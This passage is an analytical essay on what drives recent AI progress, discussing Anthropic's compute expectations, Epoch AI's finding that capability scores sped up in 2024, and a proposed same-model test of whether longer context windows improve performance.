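McCandlish likewise credits algorithms with much of the recent progress, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. In 2023 Anthropic expected the computation used to train the largest models to grow about a thousandfold in five years, which was a main reason it expected rapid progress. If algorithms now matter more than it expected, its old policy of keeping them private probably slows progress more than withholding a product feature would.

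Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch AI associates the change with reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The scores of OpenAI's o1 and o3 support this, and o3's window was only a fifth as long as the one Google was selling. The change came between Google's preview of a million-token window and the window's general release, so the timing could easily mislead someone looking for an effect of long windows.

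The index is also too imprecise to show a modest effect from a single launch. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The best scores have recently risen by about 14 points a year, so the interval spans almost six months of progress, which is too wide to detect a two-month gain from a longer window.

Testing one model with two window limits would avoid most of this uncertainty, because everything else would stay the same. The tests would need to include tasks too long for the shorter window; otherwise the two versions would score nearly the same. Anthropic could run this comparison on Claude Sonnet 4, which it has sold with both a short window and a long one.
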